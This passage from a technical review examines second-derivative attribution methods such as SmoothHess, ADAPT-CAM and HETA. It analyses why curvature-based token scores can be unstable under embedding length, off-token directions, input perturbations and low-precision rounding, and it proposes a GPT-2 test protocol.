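When d is large, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions almost always has a length close to σ√d. Torop and colleagues therefore set σ to about ρ/√d to study how a network behaves at distance ρ from an input. For a 4,096-dimensional embedding and a distance of 1, σ would be 1/64. Adding this noise to every token of a 512-token prompt moves each embedding by about 1, but the whole prompt by about 23. Adding it only to token i moves the whole prompt by about 1. Multiplying that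 noise by the gradients at every position still gives the Hessian's diagonal block for token i and its cross blocks with the other tokens.

The sign of the measured interaction can change with the blurring radius, and each sign can be right for its own scale. In one of Torop and colleagues' artificial datasets, the label contains the term x₁x₂ within 1.2 of the origin and −5x₁x₂ beyond that. For this target function, the blurred cross derivative at the origin is 1.0 with σ = 0.2, about zero with σ = 0.4 and −4.8 with σ = 1. A network trained on the data showed the same change from the inner interaction to the outer one as the noise increased.

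The usual alternative, replacing every ReLU with softplus, smooths each neuron separately, so it has no such direct link to distance. In another dataset, the coefficient of x₁x₂ is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant, which averages to 2.5. At the origin, SmoothHess gave about 2.5 for all but the smallest amounts of noise. The softplus version matched this only over a narrow range of sharpness values.

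### How much the blurred Hessian adds

The main experiment tests how well a gradient and Hessian predict a network's output at random points near an image. The table gives the mean squared error for the predicted class's logit at points within a distance of 1 from the image. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

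| Prediction based on | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.067 | 0.060 | 5.0 |
| Softplus gradient | 0.00039 | 0.00026 | 0.52 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 0.000081 | 0.000065 | 0.25 |
| Blurred gradient | 0.00039 | 0.00026 | 0.49 |
| Blurred gradient and Hessian | 0.000067 | 0.000043 | 0.12 |

The blurred gradient with its Hessian had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, distance and output (a logit or an internal neuron), even though only three values of σ were tried, compared with more than a hundred softplus settings. In the table, blurring the gradient cuts the error by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and by more than 170 on the other two datasets. Adding the Hessian then cuts it by a further factor of four to six.

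The plain gradient's squared error grew about fourfold each time the distance doubled. A wrong slope produces this pattern, whereas missing curvature would make it grow about sixteenfold. Most of the improvement therefore comes from measuring the slope over a wider area, which doesn't require second derivatives.

The benefit of curvature was smaller in a test of adversarial attacks, which are small changes meant to make the network misclassify an image. At a distance of 0.75 on MNIST, accuracy fell to 56.0 per cent with the plain gradient, 48.8 per cent with the blurred gradient and 48.0 per cent with both the blurred gradient and the blurred Hessian. The last difference is three of the 400 test images. Across all settings, adding the blurred Hessian to the blurred gradient lowered accuracy by at most a further 3.5 percentage points, or seven of 200 images, and it made the attack weaker at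 the largest distance on CIFAR-10. Attacks using the unblurred Hessian of the class probability did worse than attacks using the blurred gradient alone in 14 of 15 settings.

### Curvature from ordinary backpropagation

SmoothHess never differentiates a gradient, so it works with the fused attention kernels that don't support a second backward pass. Torop and colleagues note that storing the full matrix becomes expensive for large inputs, but a token score doesn't require it. The trace of token i's blurred block is the average of

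δᵢ·(gᵢ(X + δ) − gᵢ(X − δ))/(2σ²),

where gᵢ is the gradient at token i. Two ordinary gradients give one reading for every token in the prompt. They take about as much arithmetic as one reverse-over-reverse Hessian-vector product, with only the memory of ordinary backpropagation. The average of the same gradients is the blurred gradient, so a first-order score for comparison takes almost no further computation.

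For a quadratic function, this reading equals that of a shared Gaussian probe, so it has the same noise from the cross blocks. The formula is also a finite difference, but its step length is part of SmoothHess's definition, so σ can be large enough to limit rounding errors. However, the result describes a neighbourhood of the prompt, and few of the points in it correspond to real tokens.

Besides the image classifiers, Torop and colleagues examined a network that predicts lung function from a recording of a patient's breath. In a recording with an early cough, the first half-second interacted most strongly with the plateau that the cough caused. This result is plausible but comes from a single example. They did not test language models.

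### Curvature scores for tabular data

Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, use second derivatives to describe what kind of effect each input feature has across a whole dataset. After replacing ReLU with softplus, they compute four numbers per feature:

- Impact is the average size of the first derivative.
- Volatility is the variance of the first derivative across examples.
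- Non-linearity is the average size of the feature's own second derivative.
- Interaction is the average size of its mixed second derivatives, summed over all other features.

Najafi and colleagues' clearest practical test uses artificial loan data with no simple linear effects. Ridge regression, a linear model, explained almost none of the variation, with an R² of 0.009. A small neural network trained on the same data gave the debt-to-income ratio a high non-linearity score and two other features high interaction scores. When they added the square of the ratio and the product of the other two features to the linear model, its R² rose to 0.697.

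The scores pointed to the right terms, but the search was easy because the four features in the published table have only ten possible squares and pairwise products, few enough to try them all. Volatility, which needs only gradients, also ranks the debt-to-income ratio first and the two interacting features next. Unlike volatility, second derivatives distinguish a feature whose own effect is curved from one whose effect depends on another feature.

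Najafi and colleagues also trained an image classifier on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land. During training, the network's sensitivity moved from the bird to the background. The ratio of central to outer sensitivity, which uses only first derivatives, fell from 1.15 to 0.36, and accuracy on unusual combinations of bird and background stayed near 30 per cent. The maps of non-linearity and interaction looked much like the map of impact, which Najafi and colleagues attribute partly to their coarse estimate of interactions. They leave transformers to future work. Averaging over a dataset would also be less meaningful for text prompts, because tokens at the same position in different prompts need not have anything in common.

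### A Hessian multiplied by ones

Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, use curvature to reduce a score instead of raising it. Their method, ADAPT-CAM, produces a class activation map, a heat map made by adding up the channels of a network's last feature map with different weights. It multiplies the Hessian of the class probability, taken with respect to that feature map, by a vector of ones. For channel k, let E be the sum of squared gradients, and let Q be the sum of the sizes of this product's entries, each multiplied by the size of the activation. The channel's curvature factor is approximately

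(1 + λQ/E)^(−p),

where the method chooses λ and p separately for each image. A channel with high curvature for its gradient gets a lower weight because its gradient is a less reliable guide to larger changes. HETA does the opposite and adds curvature to a token's importance.

Choosing λ for each image avoids HETA's problem of adding quantities with different units. By definition, λ makes the typical value of λQ/E equal to 1, so rescaling the activations doesn't change the factor. A small λ therefore doesn't indicate a small correction, although Sahar and colleagues interpret it that way for three of their four networks.

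On ImageNet, ADAPT-CAM had the best average on all four quality measures for all four networks. In an ablation on 250 images with DenseNet-121, one measure tracked the class probability as pixels were deleted, most important first, so lower is better. The full method scored 0.106, and the version without curvature scored 0.162, the worst of the ten modified versions. That version sets λ to zero, which makes the factor 1 for every channel and so removes this weighting step. The ablation therefore doesn't test whether a weight based on gradients alone would work as well.

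A vector of ones is also a poor probe because it measures how the gradient changes when all activations rise together, so entries of opposite sign in a row of the Hessian cancel. For the matrix [1 −1; −1 1], the product is zero even though each activation has a second derivative of 1. A vector of random signs would take the same amount of computation, and averaging over a few draws would avoid missing the same curvature every time.

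In the two convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, only piecewise linear operations lie between the last feature map and the logits, so the curvature there comes entirely from the softmax, as in CASO, and first derivatives of the logits would be enough to compute it. The other two networks are transformers, and the result for one of them, ViT-B/16, is hard to interpret. Sahar and colleagues take the image-patch vectors from the output of its last block, but the standard version predicts from a separate class token. The gradient and Hessian at those patch vectors would then be zero, and Sahar and colleagues don't say how the method avoids this.

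## Instability that more probes do not remove

Averaging over more probes brings a curvature score closer to the value from the exact Hessian, but that value can still be misleading. It depends on the length of a token's embedding and on directions that lead to no real token, and it can change sharply when the input moves slightly. Low-precision arithmetic adds errors that are the same for every probe. A split-half check detects none of these problems.

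### Short embeddings and large Hessians

Most current language models normalise the vector at each position before every attention and feedforward block, which means dividing it by a measure of its own size. The result depends on the vector's direction but not on its length. Suppose the target score f depends on one token's embedding e only through such a step, with all other tokens fixed. Then f(ce) = f(e) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to e gives c∇f(ce) = ∇f(e), and differentiating again gives c²H(ce) = H(e), so

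∇f(ce) = ∇f(e)/c and H(ce) = H(e)/c².

Doubling the embedding's length halves the gradient and divides every entry of the token's Hessian block by four. The trace, the Frobenius norm and HETA's S also fall by a factor of four, although f has not changed.

For example, the cosine f = x/√(x² + y²) has a second derivative with respect to y of −1/ℓ² at the point (ℓ, 0). This is −4 for a length of 0.5, −1 for a length of 1 and −0.25 for a length of 2. It is larger in magnitude for shorter vectors because a step of fixed size turns them through a larger angle.

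The length of the embeddings can change a ranking. In the worked example of HETA, storing every embedding at twice the length moved "hat" from first place to second. In a model whose output does not depend on embedding length, doubling the length of the "hat" embedding alone would do the same.

Residual connections weaken the effect but don't remove it. The first attention block normalises each embedding on its own, so a token's contribution to other positions in that layer follows the rule almost exactly. Normalisation layers also add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only for very short vectors. The model then adds the block's output b to the original embedding e and normalises the sum. If b stays fixed while e changes, the relevant length is that of e + b. In the cosine example with b = (1, 0), the second derivative becomes −1/(ℓ + 1)². Doubling ℓ from 1 to 2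 divides it by 2.25, and doubling ℓ from 10 to 20 divides it by 3.6.

One remedy is to multiply the curvature score by the embedding's squared length. This correction is exact when f does not depend on the embedding's length, but too strong when residual connections matter. In the example with b = (1, 0), the corrected sizes are 0.11, 0.25 and 0.44 for lengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, so longer embeddings now get larger scores. Ranking the tokens with and without the correction shows whether the choice matters for a given prompt.

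Another remedy is to use the curvature along actual token differences, which doesn't depend on the units of the embedding table. A short embedding can still make the result far too large. Moving the cosine's input from (ℓ, 0) to (0, 1) lowers f by 1 for any ℓ, but the second-order estimate of the fall is 1/(2ℓ²). This is 0.5 for ℓ = 1 and 8 for ℓ = 0.25, although a cosine can't fall by more than 2. A Taylor expansion becomes less reliable as a vector gets closer to zero, where normalisation isn't smooth. Splitting the replacement into several steps helps, as does running the model on the changed prompt.

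### Directions that lead to no token

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed direction has a typical size of 1/√4,096, or about 1.6 per cent. Its square averages 0.024 per cent, which is the weight of the curvature along one particular replacement in the trace. The cosine stays small even with a large vocabulary. If 128,000 possible replacements pointed in random directions, the one closest to a given probe would typically have a cosine with it of only about 7 per cent.

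Suppose all plausible replacements for tokens A and B lie in the same ten of the 4,096 embedding dimensions. Token A has a curvature of 1 in each of those ten dimensions and 0.01 in each of the others, so its trace is about 51. Token B has no curvature in the ten dimensions and 0.02 in each of the others, so its trace is about 82. The trace ranks B first, although the second-order term is zero for every plausible replacement of B. Adding probes only makes this ranking more certain. The Frobenius norm ranks A first, with 3.2 against 1.3, because squaring gives more weight to large curvatures. But the norm would also be misleading if B had large curvatures in dimensions that no plausible replacement uses.

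A model's behaviour on real inputs doesn't determine these curvatures. If a function is defined on a smooth surface inside a larger space, one can extend it to the whole space and freely choose its derivatives at right angles to the surface. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses this theorem to argue that someone who trains a model adversarially can manipulate its explanations.

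Text allows more freedom to change the curvature than data on a smooth surface does, because the embeddings of real tokens are isolated points. One could add λ‖eᵢ − a‖² to the target score near each vocabulary embedding a, with the term fading smoothly to zero before the next embedding. The term and its gradient are zero at every real token, so scores on real text and explanations based on gradients there stay the same. But the trace of every token's block rises by 2λd, which is 8.2 for λ = 0.001 and d = 4,096. A similar linear term would change the gradients.

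Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a function, and training may well favour smoother ones. Still, two models could give identical outputs on every possible text but have different curvature scores. Replacing one real token with another would have the same measured effect in both.

### Small changes to the input

When an embedding moves by a small δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, and the Hessian itself changes at a rate set by the third derivatives. Each differentiation multiplies the amplitude of a fine ripple by its frequency. The function 0.001 sin(30x) is never more than 0.001 from zero, but its slope reaches 0.03, its second derivative 0.9 and its third derivative 27. If a model's target score contained this ripple, the score would hardly change, but moving x by about 0.1 can turn the ripple's curvature from 0.9 to −0.9.

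The number of dimensions makes this instability worse for some scores. Suppose moving the input by δ changes the curvature in any unit direction by at most L₃‖δ‖. The Frobenius norm of a block with 4,096 rows can then change by up to 64 times that amount, and the trace or HETA's S by up to 4,096 times. The extreme case occurs when the curvature shifts equally in all directions. A stability lemma by Pramanik and colleagues limits the change in HETA's score to a constant times the size of the move, but gives no value for the constant. In their noise test, curvature alone was about four times as sensitive as masking alone.

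In Zhang and Wang's estimates for attention heads in GPT-2, L₃ was typically highest in the first layer. Its median over all layers was 0.0014, but the largest value was 4.9, about 3,500 times as high. These figures are lower bounds because each comes from a single direction. The third derivative of a single activation function is at most about 0.78 for GeLU and 0.31 for SiLU, so the extreme values probably come from the weights and the way layers combine. Short embeddings probably also cause instability. For a function that doesn't depend on the embedding's length, halving that length makes the Hessian four times as large and the third derivatives eight times as large.

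Years before HETA used input curvature to measure importance, research on image classifiers treated large curvature as a warning that explanations might be unstable. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small changes to an image that would alter its explanation but not its predicted class. When they shifted each pixel value up or down by 8 at random, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000, on average over 512 ImageNet images. This held for the plain gradient, for IG and for DeepLIFT, a related method. Deliberately chosen changes altered the explanations more, although IG was the hardest of the three to attack.

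Ghorbani and colleagues explain the result with the formula Hδ. They also point out that each explanation is correct for its own input, because the network's gradient differs between the two images. The same is true of an exact Hessian, so estimating the Hessian more accurately wouldn't make it stable.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) shows that an image can be altered so that its explanation looks like that of another image. In one case, a slightly altered picture of a dog received the explanation of a cat picture, with almost no change in the network's output. The paper proves that moving along a surface of inputs with the same output turns the gradient by at most the surface's largest principal curvature times the distance travelled. Apart from its sign, the curvature in a unit direction u along the surface is u'Hu divided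 by the length of the gradient, where H is the Hessian. The gradient is therefore easiest to manipulate where the Hessian is large compared with it. HETA can give a token a high score because the Hessian is large relative to the gradient, but this shows only that a gradient-based estimate is unreliable, not that the token matters.

Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing each ReLU with a softplus of low sharpness β when computing the explanation. Their bound on how much the explanation can change is proportional to β. Lowering β should help a curvature score even more, because the largest second derivative of a softplus is proportional to β and the largest third derivative to β². But the smoothed network is a different function, so its curvature differs from that of the original model.

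Training also affects how stable an explanation is. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that a larger learning rate leads to networks with lower input curvature. They measured how far a small change to an image could turn its gradient, with a penalty for changing the prediction. The table gives this sensitivity, where lower is more stable, and the accuracy on Imagenette, a small image dataset.

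| Training | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 77% | 0.11 | 67% |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 83% | 0.07 | 73% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.11 | 84% | 0.08 | 74% |
| Smoother activations after training | 0.00 | 10% | 0.06 | 59% |

If the penalty for changing the prediction is small, 0.61 corresponds to turning the gradient by about 36 degrees and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The large learning rate gave nearly the same results as penalizing input gradients, which made training about four times slower. Stability isn't enough by itself, as the last row shows. Swapping the activations after training gave ResNet-50 a perfectly stable explanation, but its predictions were no better than chance.

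Input curvature therefore depends partly on training settings, so comparing the raw curvature scores of two models can be misleading. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that the gains often don't carry over to explanations based on softmax attention. In their account, a large learning rate lets attention concentrate on fewer tokens, which makes the attention pattern easier to disrupt. This could affect HETA, whose gate is built from attention weights. But Mehrpanah and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch and measured the stability of gradients and attention, not of Hessians.

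### Rounding in second derivatives

An exact HVP avoids the magnified rounding errors of finite differences, but it can still lose accuracy when it subtracts nearly equal numbers. For the two-way attention weight p, the second derivative is the slope multiplied by 1 − 2p. If p is 0.51, bfloat16 rounds it to about 0.5117. The slope is still accurate to within 0.02 per cent, but 1 − 2p becomes −0.0234 instead of −0.02, which makes the second derivative 17 per cent too large in magnitude. Every probe uses the same rounded p, so averaging over more probes doesn't reduce this error.

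Rounding especially harms scores that sum absolute values. Suppose a token's true block is zero, but rounding leaves an error of about 0.001 in each of the 4,096 entries of the HVP. HETA's S is then about 4 instead of zero, however many probes one uses. A trace estimate multiplies the same errors by random signs before summing them. If the errors are unrelated to the signs, the estimate from a single probe is off by about 0.06, and averaging over more probes reduces this further.

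The attention implementation can similarly affect the scores, because two kernels that compute the same formula may add its terms in different orders and so round differently. Replacing the exact HVP with the Gauss-Newton part or a finite difference can have a larger effect. Scores are therefore comparable only if the number format, the attention implementation and the method of computing the HVP are known. Neither Pramanik and colleagues nor Zhang and Wang report how much their results change with the number format or the attention kernel.

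### A test protocol

A small model such as GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 entries, is enough to test a curvature score for all these problems. The model and its derivatives should use float32, with attention written in ordinary matrix operations. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the average benefit of the HVP correction settled after 10 to 15 prompts, but each prompt gave results for hundreds of components. A 30-token prompt gives only 30 token scores, so 100 prompts would be safer.

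1. Compute the scores with five random seeds, and add probes until the rankings from different seeds have a correlation of at least 0.9. Then keep the probes fixed and move each embedding in a random direction by 1 per cent of its length. If the highest-ranked tokens change while the target score barely moves, the score is too unstable to explain that prediction.

2. For a few prompts, compute every token's full block in float32. This takes 768 HVPs per token, or 23,040 for 30 tokens. The blocks give the exact trace and Frobenius norm, and multiplying them by random sign vectors gives S without further HVPs. Repeat the calculation in bfloat16 and with any other attention implementation under consideration. A different ranking counts against using the score with those settings.

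3. Replace each token with 20 plausible alternatives and run the model on each changed prompt, which takes 600 forward passes for 30 tokens. Record the average size of the change in the target score, and the average error of the gradient's estimate of that change. A curvature score should at least predict the error, because curvature is what the gradient leaves out. If it predicts neither quantity, it has failed as a measure of what real replacements do.

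4. Give the network random weights with the same spread as the trained ones, but keep the embedding table. Researchers have used weight randomisation on image explanations since before 2019. If the random network ranks the tokens in much the same order as the trained one, the score depends mainly on embedding lengths, token positions or the architecture, and not on what the model has learned.

5. Replace the curvature term with the squared length of the token's gradient. Multiply both terms by the squared embedding length, or neither. Choose the weight of each term on half the prompts and compare their predictions of the measured changes on the other half. If curvature does no better, the second derivatives add nothing useful to the score.

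Singla and colleagues proved that first- and second-order explanations nearly agree, but their proof covers only confident predictions. The comparison with squared gradients therefore also needs prompts with several plausible continuations, where curvature is most likely to add information.

If a curvature score fails only in bfloat16, that is a reason to use higher precision, and rescaling might improve a ranking that follows embedding length. The strongest evidence against the score would be that its exact float32 values, which more probes could not improve, predict the effects of real replacements no better than squared gradients do, even on prompts with several plausible continuations.
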